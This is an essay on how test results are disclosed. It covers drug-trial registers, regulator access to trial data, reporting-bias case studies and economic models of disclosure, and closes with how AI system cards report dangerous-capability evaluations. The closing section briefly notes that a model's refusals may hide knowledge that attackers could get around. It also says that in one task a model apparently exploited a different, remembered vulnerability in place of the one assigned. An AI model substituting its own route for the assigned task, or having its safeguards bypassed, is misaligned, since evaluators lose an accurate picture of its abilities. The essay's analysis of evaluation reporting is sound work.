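Outsiders can see much more of a drug's test record than of an aircraft's. A public register lists most trials before anyone knows the results. The FDA receives data on individual patients, which it can use to check the company's analysis. Authorities in Europe and Canada publish the company's study reports after deciding whether to approve the drug, so outsiders can check the authorities' work.

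### Registering trials before the results

A company that runs ten trials and publishes the best two is doing much the same as one that drops failed battery tests, and the remedy, a register of every trial started, is also much the same. The United States opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would soon publish only trials that were publicly registered before the first patient enrolled. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for most drug trials after the earliest phase and required companies to post results, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

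Each registry entry names the trial's main outcome in advance, so if a company registers a trial to count heart attacks over two years and then publishes a paper about blood pressure after six months, any reader can spot the switch. The results must include tables of adverse events, and the National Library of Medicine's *Adverse Event Information* describes a separate table for deaths from all causes. These tables come at the end of the trial and don't replace expedited reports.

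Many companies and universities miss the deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (Lancet, 2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the US law. Only 41% had reported on time, and 36% had not reported at all. The researchers could count the unreported trials only because the register listed them.

### What the FDA receives

A company applying for FDA approval of a new drug must report every investigation of the drug that it sponsored, under 21 CFR 314.50, which CustomsMobile's *Content and format of an NDA* reproduces. If the company abandoned a controlled trial, it must still submit the protocol and briefly describe the results. It must also update the safety data four months after applying, and again if it resubmits after a refusal.

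The FDA wants more than reports, and it explained why when it rewrote the rule in 1985. FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* distinguishes four kinds of record:

| Record | Who makes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, such as patient charts, X-rays and laboratory results | Trial doctor or hospital | Nobody routinely, but the FDA can audit them |
| Case report form, listing all the data collected on one patient | Trial doctor | The company, which passes some on to the FDA |
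| Tabulation, with the same figures arranged in tables, patient by patient | Company | FDA |
| Summary, with the company's analysis | Company | FDA |

Companies previously had to submit every case report form. A typical application covered 1,000 to 3,000 patients with 5 to 50 pages each, or 5,000 to 150,000 pages in total. Some companies wanted to send only summaries, but the FDA refused, arguing that a summary always reflects its writer's judgement about which data matter. Consumer groups, on the other hand, feared that the agency would lose sight of the individual patient. The FDA decided to require tabulated data for every patient and full forms only for the cases most likely to reveal a safety problem. It expected this to cut the number of forms it routinely requested by about 75%.

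Under the current wording in the eCFR, the company must send the full case report form for each patient who died during a trial or left it because of an adverse event, "whether believed to be drug related or not", including patients on placebo. The FDA can waive this requirement for a particular study or ask for any other forms it needs. If the company takes more than 30 days to supply them, the FDA may extend its review. An equivalent rule for the emergency battery would require a line of figures for each of the ten runs, plus the complete bench records of runs 6 and 9, whatever the company thought had caused their results.

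This trigger is harder to manipulate than the one for expedited reports, because nobody has to decide whether the drug caused the death. It is less reliable for patients who leave the trial. If a doctor records that a patient "withdrew consent" when the drug was making her ill, her form may stay with the company. The FDA's audits offer some protection. According to the 1985 document, the agency routinely picked two or more critical studies in each application and compared the forms with the doctors' own records.

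### Study reports after the decision

A journal article on a trial might be ten pages long, while the clinical study report that the company writes for the regulator often has hundreds or thousands of pages, including the protocol and the statistical methods. Applied Clinical Trials' *Death Waivers* quotes an international guideline under which each death and each other serious adverse event should be described in a brief narrative.

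The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, began publishing these reports in October 2016 under a rule called Policy 0070. The policy covers refused and withdrawn applications as well as approved ones, so a company can't keep a bad trial secret by withdrawing its application. Anyone can register to read the reports. The EMA suspended the programme in December 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and during the suspension published reports only for Covid-19 products. The programme resumed in September 2023, starting with new active substances. Health Canada has published similar reports since March 2019, under regulations that end the confidentiality of most clinical information once it has made its decision on a drug.

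Neither authority publishes patient-level datasets. A second phase of Policy 0070 was supposed to cover them but never started, and the EMA has traditionally assessed drugs without requesting them. The FDA does receive patient-level data and often redoes the company's analysis, but it mostly publishes its own reviewers' reports on approved drugs. In 2018 it launched a pilot to publish companies' study reports, which produced reports on one drug before the FDA ended it in 2020.

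### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

FDA reviewers' reports made it possible to measure how much medical journals left out. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) identified 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, in the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA had all 74 because companies had to register with it any trial they meant to use in an application. Companies also had to state beforehand how they would analyse the results. Turner and colleagues then searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the companies if they couldn't find one.

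| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable or negative | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them (94%) as positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The 11 misleading articles all presented a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine left out the planned main outcome, and the other two played it down.

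Turner and colleagues also compared the size of the benefit, using a standard measure called Hedges's g. This is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. They worked it out from each trial's t statistic, the usual test of whether two averages differ:

g = t × √(1/n_drug + 1/n_placebo)

The average g was 0.31 in the FDA's figures for all 74 trials and 0.41, about a third higher, in the journal articles. A g of 0.31 means the average patient on the drug did better than about 62% of patients on placebo, and a g of 0.41 raises this to 66%.

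Part of the gap comes from missing trials and part from how companies and researchers wrote up the others. When Turner and colleagues averaged only the published trials, using the FDA's figures for them, the result was 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials, which averaged 0.15, therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the gap, and the rewriting of results in the articles accounts for the remaining 0.04. A register that showed only which trials existed would have revealed the missing trials but not the rewritten results.

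The results don't show that antidepressants are useless. The typical trial had about 150 patients, and with 75 in each group, a drug needs a g of about 0.32 to reach statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.31, nearly half of all honestly analyzed trials will reach significance and the rest will miss it by chance, which is close to what the FDA saw. A much larger analysis, *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, pooled 522 published and unpublished trials and found that all 21 drugs worked better than placebo, although the effects were mostly modest.

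Missing trials could easily mislead a doctor choosing between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks down 74 trials of 12 antidepressants by drug. Every trial of fluoxetine had been published, compared with only 40% of those of sertraline and a third of those of bupropion. Statisticians often look for missing trials by plotting published results against trial size, since small trials with poor results are the most likely to go unpublished and leave a gap in the plot. The plots for these 12 drugs showed no such gap, although 23 of the trials were missing.

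Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had never submitted the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. Reporting has improved since. In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that the journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants and 7 of the 15 negative ones, compared with 3 of 36 negative ones in the earlier study. The numbers are small, though, and more than half of the negative results were still missing or misreported.

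### Three trials that looked different in full

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach. The VIGOR trial compared it with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The New England Journal of Medicine published the results in November 2000. The paper's analysis included 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the naproxen group, but did not include three more in the rofecoxib group. In December 2005 the journal's editors wrote in an expression of concern that at least two of the authors had known about the three cases well before publication.

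The authors replied that the three heart attacks had come after a cut-off date fixed in advance. The editors answered that nobody had told them this date was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems. The trial results therefore included an extra month of data on the stomach problems rofecoxib was supposed to prevent, but not on the heart problems it might cause.

Adding the three omitted cases to the 17 reported raises the ratio only from about four to five, and it was already worrying at four. The omitted cases do more to undermine the paper's reassuring claim that the extra risk was concentrated in a small group of patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts, because none of the three belonged to that group. The FDA had all 20 cases by early 2001 and posted them on its website, but the warning on the label didn't change until April 2002. Merck withdrew the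 drug in September 2004, after another trial confirmed the risk.

Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) partly because a 2003 analysis of ten trials had found that it prevented complications and hospital admissions. Employees of Roche, the drug's maker, co-wrote the analysis, and only two of the ten trials had been published in full in a journal. A team from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, started asking for the rest in 2009 and received the full study reports in 2013. Its 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and made about one patient in 22 vomit, but found no reduction in hospital admissions.

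That argument continued after the full data became available. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, with funding from Roche, analysed patient-level data for people with confirmed influenza and found that 0.6% of those on oseltamivir went into hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo. The Cochrane team had counted everyone in the trials, partly because a doctor who prescribes the drug often doesn't know whether the patient has flu. A 2023 analysis by Hanula and colleagues, also limited to confirmed cases but with more trials, found no clear reduction in hospital admissions, like the Cochrane review. The two sides still disagree about which patients to count, but outsiders can now follow the disagreement, which was impossible while eight of the ten trials were unavailable to them.

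The third case is Study 329, in which the company that became GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tested the antidepressant paroxetine against placebo and an older drug in 275 adolescents. The 2001 paper described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective. In 2015, Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial in the BMJ according to its original protocol and found that paroxetine was no better than placebo on either of the planned main outcomes. They also counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, compared with 5 in the 2001 paper. Some of the additional cases had been hard to find because the company had coded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a term that suggests moodiness.

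Le Noury and colleagues found these cases by reading the company's full report and then the case report forms, which GSK let them see only on a remote screen. The forms ran to about 77,000 pages. They read those of 93 patients, a third of the total, and estimated that this took a thousand hours. The FDA had told GSK in 2002 that the trial failed to show a benefit, and never approved paroxetine for adolescents. Doctors could prescribe it anyway, and most of them had to rely on the paper.

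### A rereading that mostly failed

Access to full data can also produce a false, or at least exaggerated, alarm. Rosiglitazone, sold by GSK as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with diabetes. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic pooled 42 trials of the drug and calculated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. They took many of the results from a public website that GSK had set up to settle a New York State lawsuit over paroxetine.

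GSK's main defence of rosiglitazone was RECORD, a trial of 4,447 patients. Its 2009 results showed that 321 patients on rosiglitazone had died of or been hospitalised for cardiovascular causes, against 323 on other treatments. However, patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, which can influence what doctors report. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, reviewed a sample of the case report forms. He concluded that many cases had been mishandled and that the mistakes favoured rosiglitazone by about four to one. Later that year the FDA severely restricted the drug and ordered an independent check of the trial.

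For the check, specialists at the Duke Clinical Research Institute reclassified the deaths, heart attacks and strokes from the original records without knowing which drug each patient had taken. Their results, published in 2013, were very close to the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions that November.

The check was limited because GSK paid for it and because it could not find heart attacks that doctors had never recorded. RECORD was also too small to settle the question Nissen and Wolski had raised. It estimated 14% more heart attacks on rosiglitazone, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% fewer to 63% more, which is compatible with both no effect and the 43% increase they had reported. In 2020 Wallach and colleagues pooled patient-level data from 33 trials and found a 33% increase in a combined measure of heart attack, heart failure and death, mostly because of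 heart failure. Marciniak seems to have been largely wrong that bias had changed RECORD's result, but his reading of the forms led to a better test of the trial than anyone would otherwise have done.

### Patient privacy

Trial records contain intimate details, and removing names may not be enough to conceal patients' identities. A reader might recognise an 81-year-old woman with a rare tumour who fell ill in a particular month, especially if a local newspaper had written about her. The EMA and Health Canada therefore suggest limiting the probability of identifying any patient to 0.09, or roughly one in eleven. To meet this limit, each patient must look the same as at least ten others in the details that remain.

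Patients worry less about sharing their trial data than companies and hospitals do on their behalf. Mello, Lieou and Goodman surveyed 771 trial participants in the United States and reported in 2018 that 93% would probably let university scientists use their data, and 82% would let companies use them. Trial participants may be more willing than most people to share their data, but only participants' data are at issue here.

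I don't think redaction fully answers the privacy objection, because the most identifying parts of a study report are often the most useful. The narrative of a single death gives the patient's age, illnesses and last days, and a company that blacks it out to protect the family also removes the best evidence about a rare harm. Patients with rare diseases are even harder to protect, because there may be fewer than ten similar patients. Gated access handles this problem better than publication. Several companies and universities let approved researchers analyse patient data on a secure system, under a contract that forbids them to identify anyone.

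### Trade secrets

Companies also argue that study reports reveal how they design trials and deal with regulators. They say a rival could save years by copying these methods, or could use a published report to get its own version approved in a country with weak protection for test data. The law treats other kinds of safety data differently. US emission results are generally public, while many aviation safety reports are protected from release.

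In January 2020, the EU Court of Justice rejected the argument that study reports should be presumed confidential as a whole, although its Advocate General had advised accepting it. PTC Therapeutics had made the argument to stop the EMA from giving a third party the study report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. MSD had made it to protect toxicology studies of a flea and tick treatment for dogs. The Court held that a company must identify specific passages and explain how releasing them would harm it, and that the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not merely hypothetical. The two cases concerned requests for documents under the EU's general access law, but a ruling for the companies would have made Policy 0070 very difficult to defend.

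Few passages seem to pass that kind of test. In its report on the first year of publication, the EMA said that only about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages, or roughly 130, contained redactions for commercial reasons. This is partly because the EMA rejected many of the redactions that companies proposed. But companies kept applying for European approval, which suggests that they could tolerate the result. The risk of copying abroad is more serious. The EMA's terms of use forbid using the reports to support another application, but they are hard to enforce in countries that ignore them.

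### Bad reanalyses, cost and low use

A hostile analyst who tries enough ways of analyzing a large dataset can find an apparent harm in almost any trial, and rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers have a motive to do so. The usual safeguard is to require researchers to submit an analysis plan before they see the data, as the platforms that companies use for sharing generally do. Most reanalyses also don't overturn the original findings. In a 2018 BMJ study, Naudet and colleagues requested the data from 37 trials published in two journals that required data sharing. They obtained usable data for 17 trials and reproduced all the main results for 14 of those. The original analysts can be as biased as their critics, as Study 329 showed, and full access lets a third party check both.

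Critics also ask whether enough people use the data to justify the expense. Navar and colleagues reported in JAMA that by the end of 2015 companies had made 3,255 trials available on three sharing platforms, and researchers had requested 505 of them. Few of the requests were to check the original result. The EMA's published reports attracted more interest, with 3,641 registered users and about 80,000 downloads in the first year.

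Access to full trial data can be valuable even if few people use it. Most trials don't need reanalysis, and one reanalysis of a drug that millions of people take may be more useful than a hundred others. Companies may also report more carefully if they know that someone could check, though I know of no good measurement of this effect. The work involved is still a problem, because a company has to anonymise thousands of pages for each drug and the authority has to review the result. The EMA's programme stopped for most drugs for nearly five years because the agency was short of staff during its move.

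### The FDA's refusal letters

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the problems. For decades it kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients had to rely on what the company chose to announce. A 2015 study by FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons for refusal in the letters, or 14%, according to Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Companies also left out the FDA's requests for a new trial about 40% of the time, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Publishes 200 Complete Response Letters*. Seven of the letters reported more deaths among patients on the drug, and only one of the seven companies disclosed this.

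In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. Most were already public, and the drugs they concerned had since been approved. That September the FDA took the more important step of adding 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish new ones promptly. The lawyers Wicks and Butler (2025) point out in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the public had never before had access to letters about drugs the FDA had not gone on to approve. By August 2026 the FDA's database held 458 letters, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letters* (2026).

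The authority writes the refusal letter, so the applicant does not decide which problems it mentions. The letter contains no patient data, but outsiders can compare it with the company's own account of the refusal. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's advice to drug companies, warns that shareholders may cite any discrepancy in court. This risk gives companies a strong reason to describe a refusal accurately.

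In April 2026 the FDA stopped publishing drug rejection letters after the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm asked the FDA to involve companies more before each release and to redact all confidential information, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). The FDA confirmed the pause in July and posted 14 more letters a few days later. It appeared to pause again in November, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

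Redaction is part of the difficulty. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, favoured publishing the letters but gave up the idea. Morrison quotes his later explanation that the obstacle was the number of people the FDA would need to redact them, and never the industry's objections. Letters of a few pages should take far less work to prepare than study reports, so an agency that can't prepare the letters for publication is unlikely to publish the reports.

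The legal basis is also shaky. FDA regulations have long presumed that even the existence of an application is confidential. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates both those regulations and the federal law on how agencies must act. Her firm advises drug companies. But the FDA evidently saw a problem too, since its plans for 2026 included a rule to allow such releases (RAPS, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, and an earlier RAPS report on Temkin's speech). Marty Makary, the commissioner who introduced the policy, asked Congress in April to write the power into law, but he has since left the agency.

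## Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

Disclosure rules affect only the tests that a company runs, so a company that must hand over bad results may avoid the tests that could produce them. The authority and the public could then know less than before. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with simple models of a seller who can learn more about a product than its buyers. Some of their work suggests that a duty to disclose may be unnecessary, because buyers will assume the worst about a seller who says nothing.

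### How silence can reveal a bad result

Suppose a company has developed a battery that is equally likely to be good, middling or poor. Aircraft owners would pay $900 for a good battery, $600 for a middling one and $300 for a poor one. The company has tested the battery, and everybody knows it has. If companies never published such results, owners would pay the average, $600.

A company with a good battery would publish its result and charge $900 rather than accept $600. Owners would then realise that a silent company has a middling or poor battery, and would pay only $450. At that price, a company with a middling battery would also publish, to get $600. Only companies with poor batteries would stay silent, so owners would pay $300 for any battery without published results. Owners can therefore infer a poor result even if no law requires the company to publish it.

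Grossman made this argument in general form in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom published a similar one the same year. In Grossman's example, if a seller guarantees that a box contains at least six apples, it must contain exactly six, because a seller with seven would have guaranteed seven and charged more.

The argument holds only if the seller can't lie, disclosure and checking cost almost nothing, and buyers know that the seller has the information and think carefully about what silence means. At least one of these conditions must have failed for the antidepressants described earlier, since most of their unfavourable trials went unpublished.

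### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Knowing that the seller has the information is often the hardest condition to meet. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can keep bad news to themselves if outsiders aren't sure they have any. Suppose only half of battery companies test, and owners can't tell which half. A silent company may have a poor result, or it may never have tested, in which case its battery is worth $600 on average. Companies with good or middling results still publish. Half of all companies are therefore silent because they didn't test, and another sixth because their result was poor:

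price without a published result = (1/2 × $600 + 1/6 × $300) / (1/2 + 1/6) = $525

A company with a poor battery now gets $525 instead of $300. Companies that never tested lose $75 each, because owners suspect them of hiding something. If nine in ten companies tested, owners would be more suspicious of silence, and the price would fall to $375.

Companies that have not tested their products would like to prove that they have nothing to hide, but it is hard to prove that a test never happened. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that a private auditor could not prove this, although a government that can compel testimony might.

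This is the formal argument for a run register. If owners can see who has tested, a company that registered a test but disclosed no result gets $300, and an untested one gets $600. An authority can likewise treat any registered run without a result as a failure. Without a register, missing results, like that of Arconic's cassette test, are easy to overlook.

### Why a company might not test at all

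Now suppose the law requires every company that tests to publish the result. Owners will pay $600 for an untested battery, because they know that a company that publishes nothing hasn't tested. A company that tests will get $900, $600 or $300, which also averages $600. On average it gains nothing from testing, so it won't pay for a test.

Without the law, owners might pay only $300 if they saw no result, because they would expect every company to test. Testing would then raise the company's expected price from $300 to $600, so the company would pay up to $300 for the test. Matthews and Postlewaite described this paradox in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985): "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

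Less testing isn't always a loss. If owners would buy the battery whatever its quality, the test affects only the price, and the money spent on testing is wasted. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguishes such information from information that can raise the value of what is sold. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose. But a safety test can raise value, for example if it leads the company to fix the battery.

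Polinsky and Shavell later showed that a duty to disclose can make society worse off. In their model, each company has a different product and can learn how dangerous it is only by paying for a test. The company can choose to prove its result to buyers, and nobody is liable for harm.

In one of their examples, with amounts multiplied by 100 here, 90% of potential customers value a product at $500 and the other 10% at $700. The expected harm to each buyer is $600 for 75% of products and $400 for the rest. Production is free. A test costs $20 per potential customer for half the companies and $100 for the rest.

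With a duty to disclose, buyers expect $550 of harm from an untested product. Only those who value it at $700 will buy it, at a price of $150, so the company earns $15 per potential customer. If it tests and gets a good result, it can sell to everybody at $100. If the result is bad, it can sell to only one customer in ten, also at $100. Testing therefore raises its expected earnings to $32.50, a gain of $17.50. Even the cheaper test costs more than that, so the company doesn't test.

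Without the duty, companies with bad results don't publish them, so buyers estimate the harm from a product with no published result at $571. A company that publishes nothing earns only about $13, while one that tests can expect to earn about $35. The test is now worth $22, so companies whose tests cost $20 run them. Some products turn out to be safer than buyers expected, and more people benefit from them.

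Polinsky and Shavell also give an example with the opposite result, in which only 20% of products are the more dangerous kind.

| Per potential customer | 75% of products more dangerous | 20% of products more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the company, with the duty | $17.50 | $22 |
| Value of a test to the company, without it | $22 | $53 |
| Net benefit to society, with the duty | $15 | $79 |
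| Net benefit to society, without it | $16.25 | $70 |

In the second example, the companies whose tests cost $20 run them under either rule, so the duty doesn't reduce testing. Without the duty, people who value the product at $500 unknowingly buy some that cause $600 of harm.

The first example is unusually favourable to secrecy. The only people who buy a silent company's product value it at $700, so they would still want it if they knew it caused $600 of harm. Hiding the bad result makes them overpay, but they don't buy anything they should have avoided. Aircraft certification is probably closer to the second example, because most designs are reasonably safe and hiding a fault could lead people to board an aircraft they would refuse to fly in if they knew about it.

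The models also leave out an important reason to test, which is to make the product safer. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies can't use a test result this way, but a real company that sees a battery die after 12 minutes can look for a better one. It has to weigh the risk of reporting that result against the risk of selling a battery that fails in service.

Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing also depends on liability. If a company has to compensate customers for all harm, even when it took proper care, customers don't need to know the risk before buying. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure are then equivalent. If a company pays only when it was careless, a duty to disclose can still discourage testing. Full liability is of limited use when an accident could kill hundreds of people, because money can't compensate the dead and the company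 may not have enough to pay their families.

### Making some tests compulsory

A company can't avoid a bad result by skipping a test that the law requires. Suppose that, in the first example, companies with $20 tests had to run them and publish the results. They would test just as much as they do without a duty to disclose, the net benefit would again be $16.25, and buyers would also learn about bad results.

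But if the $100 tests were compulsory as well, society would lose $22.50 per potential customer, because those tests cost more than the information is worth. An authority may not know which tests are worthwhile, so it can't simply require all of them. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples of limited requirements in US law. Bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and didn't have to test how long the brake cables lasted. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was poisonous.

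A duty to disclose can discourage tests that the authority does not require. If the authority requires ten battery runs at room temperature, the company will do them, but it may decide against a further ten at −20 °C. The authority can reduce this problem by demanding extra tests, as the FAA can, but only if it notices the gap.

Who designs the test also matters. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper, predicts that simple pass/fail tests will dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. It finds that a social planner could improve the information available, and reduce wasteful spending on tests, by raising the standard for certification. A pass/fail test at 30 minutes would give a 31-minute battery the same result as a 44-minute one, so an authority that wants to know the margin has to ask for the actual time.

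### Registers and databases for drug trials

*Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) applies similar reasoning to drug trials, mainly those that companies run after approval. It compares registers, which show that a trial exists, with databases of results. In its model, a trial may show that the drug is as good as its rivals, show that it is worse, or be inconclusive. The company's profit depends on how likely doctors think the drug is to be good.

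To see how the rules differ, suppose doctors give the drug a 50% chance of being good before the trial, and the trial has an 80% chance of giving a clear answer. Suppose the company's profit is $100 million times the square of the probability doctors give to the drug being good. The company then earns $100 million if doctors are sure the drug is good, $25 million if they remain at 50%, and nothing if they are sure it is bad.

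Suppose a compulsory register and a results database make every trial and its result known. A trial has a 40% chance of a good result, a 40% chance of a bad one and a 20% chance of an inconclusive one. The company's expected profit before paying for the trial is 40% × $100 million + 20% × $25 million = $45 million. It earns $25 million without a trial, so it will pay at most $20 million for one. The limits under the other rules are calculated the same way.

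| Rule | Most the company will pay if doctors are suspicious of silence | Most it will pay if they ignore silence |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $39 million | $30 million |
| Voluntary results database | $45 million | $30 million |
| Compulsory register | $17 million | $17 million |
| Compulsory register and results database | $20 million | $20 million |

A compulsory register makes a company less willing to run a trial, because the company can now prove that it hasn't run one. In the battery example, a register raised the price of an untested battery from $525 to $600. A register lets buyers tell whether a company that reports no results ran no test or hid the results, but it also removes a penalty for not testing. This is a good reason to combine a register with required tests.

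A voluntary database works best if doctors assume that a company with no posted result has run a trial and got a bad one. The company then has a strong reason to run the trial and post anything better than a bad result. But if doctors don't expect a trial in the first place, the limit falls back to $30 million under either of the first two rules. Dahm and colleagues acknowledge that a practising doctor may not know enough to draw such conclusions, while a committee that reviews all the evidence on a drug might. An authority is in an even stronger position because it can refuse approval until it sees the results.

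The figures also depend heavily on how profits respond to doctors' opinions. If profit were $100 million times the probability, the company would expect $50 million with or without a fully disclosed trial, so it wouldn't pay for one. Dahm and colleagues think that profits rise faster than this, and cite a study in which the most successful tenth of new drugs earned 52% of the total value. The study shows how unequal drug profits are, but it is weak evidence of how much a company gains when doctors think better of one drug.

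Dahm and colleagues support, with qualifications, compulsory registers combined with results databases. In their model, these rules deter trials of drugs that doctors are already fairly sure about, where another result would teach them less. They expect them to discourage "seeding trials" in particular, which companies run mainly to get doctors used to prescribing a drug.

### What happened in practice

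Some people in the drug industry worried that firms would test less soon after the Barr ruling of 1993 tightened the treatment of failed laboratory tests. The Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented* reported on a workshop that September, where the former FDA compliance official Joel Davis warned that firms might "back off" from tests not required for a drug's release. He was concerned that FDA inspectors might misinterpret the additional results. In response to the industry's complaints, Paul Vogel of the FDA said the agency would look at a company's actions in context.

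Davis was making a prediction and had no data on whether firms had cut their tests. The prediction is plausible, because a company might avoid even a test it expected to pass if a stray result could lead to months of argument with an inspector. An authority can reduce that fear by investigating bad results without automatically treating them as violations.

The evidence on publishing trial results is better. A US rule that took effect in 2017 extended the duty to post trial results to cover drugs that the FDA had not approved. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) compared company-sponsored trials, mainly in Phase 2, from before and after the change. Phase 2 trials typically enroll several hundred patients to test whether a drug works.

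| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful Phase 2 trials with results reported within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the drug within a year | Almost 70% | Less than 50% |
| Active sites in a Phase 2 cancer trial after two years | About 8 | Fewer than 4 |

Companies reported more failures, as the rule intended, but their trials became slower and, at least for cancer drugs, smaller. Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from rivals' results. After the change, a company was less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but their results were not yet out. Trials run by universities and other non-industry sponsors slowed much less, if at all, although these sponsors improved their reporting even more than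 companies did.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The slowdown began on a smaller scale in 2015 and 2016, which could mean that companies were anticipating the rule, announced in 2014, or that something else was already slowing them down. The Covid-19 pandemic may also have delayed trials that started in 2018 or 2019, but it can't explain why trials started in 2017 were already less likely to finish within two years.

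The study also doesn't show that companies ran fewer trials overall. New registrations rose from 30 to 220 a week after medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, but this increase can't show whether the total number of trials changed, because nobody knows how many unregistered trials companies had been running before.

Some of the delay may be useful, because a company that learns of a rival's failure can avoid giving patients a similar drug that is likely to fail too. If companies are slowing down to learn from each other, they are doing so because results are published. A duty to report results only to the authority would not cause this delay, although it could still discourage the optional tests that Davis was worried about.

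## How AI test runs are reported now

AI developers usually publish the results of their dangerous-capability evaluations in a system card, a report released with a new model. Some laws and codes now require parts of this reporting, but developers still choose most of what outsiders learn about individual test runs.

### What a system card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether Astra could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Besides outside testing and laboratory studies, OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work and compared each score with an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts had done.

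| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions. A model that refuses may still have the knowledge, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

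Whether Astra exceeds the threshold on the hands-on test depends on how refusals are scored. It scores 63.33% (38 of 60) if they count as failures, which is well below the threshold, and 90% (54 of 60) if they count as successes, which is above it. Astra therefore apparently refused or only partly answered 16 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before its release, drops refusals from its scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's adjusted figure of 90% is deliberately cautious, since Astra would probably have got some of the 16 wrong. With that adjustment, Astra exceeds three of the four thresholds instead of two, and OpenAI treats it as having "High" biological capability.

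OpenAI's description of the virology test gives the number of questions, 322, but not the number of attempts. There must have been more than one, because each answer earns full credit or nothing and no whole number of right answers out of 322 gives the reported score of 55.78%. The score is presumably an average, which doesn't show how much the attempts differed.

OpenAI does state the number of attempts for ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software vulnerabilities. The model gets five attempts at each of 41 vulnerabilities, and there are 16 recognised steps towards taking control of the program. If any attempt takes control, the model earns full credit. Otherwise, OpenAI counts the distinct steps reached across the five attempts. A model that reaches steps 1 to 4 in one attempt and steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 in another gets credit for six steps, more than either attempt would earn alone.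 Like the score for at least one success in k runs, this method is generous, which is appropriate for measuring a dangerous capability.

Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that the model may have learned about these old vulnerabilities in training. The score alone does not show that in one task Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then remembered a different one and exploited that instead.

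### Elicitation, versions and corrections

OpenAI says it tried various prompts and tools "where relevant", and that its results are a lower bound on what Astra can do. More prompting, further training or longer runs might get better results. The warning is fair, but readers need some detail about what OpenAI tried before they can judge how far the results might fall below Astra's true ability.

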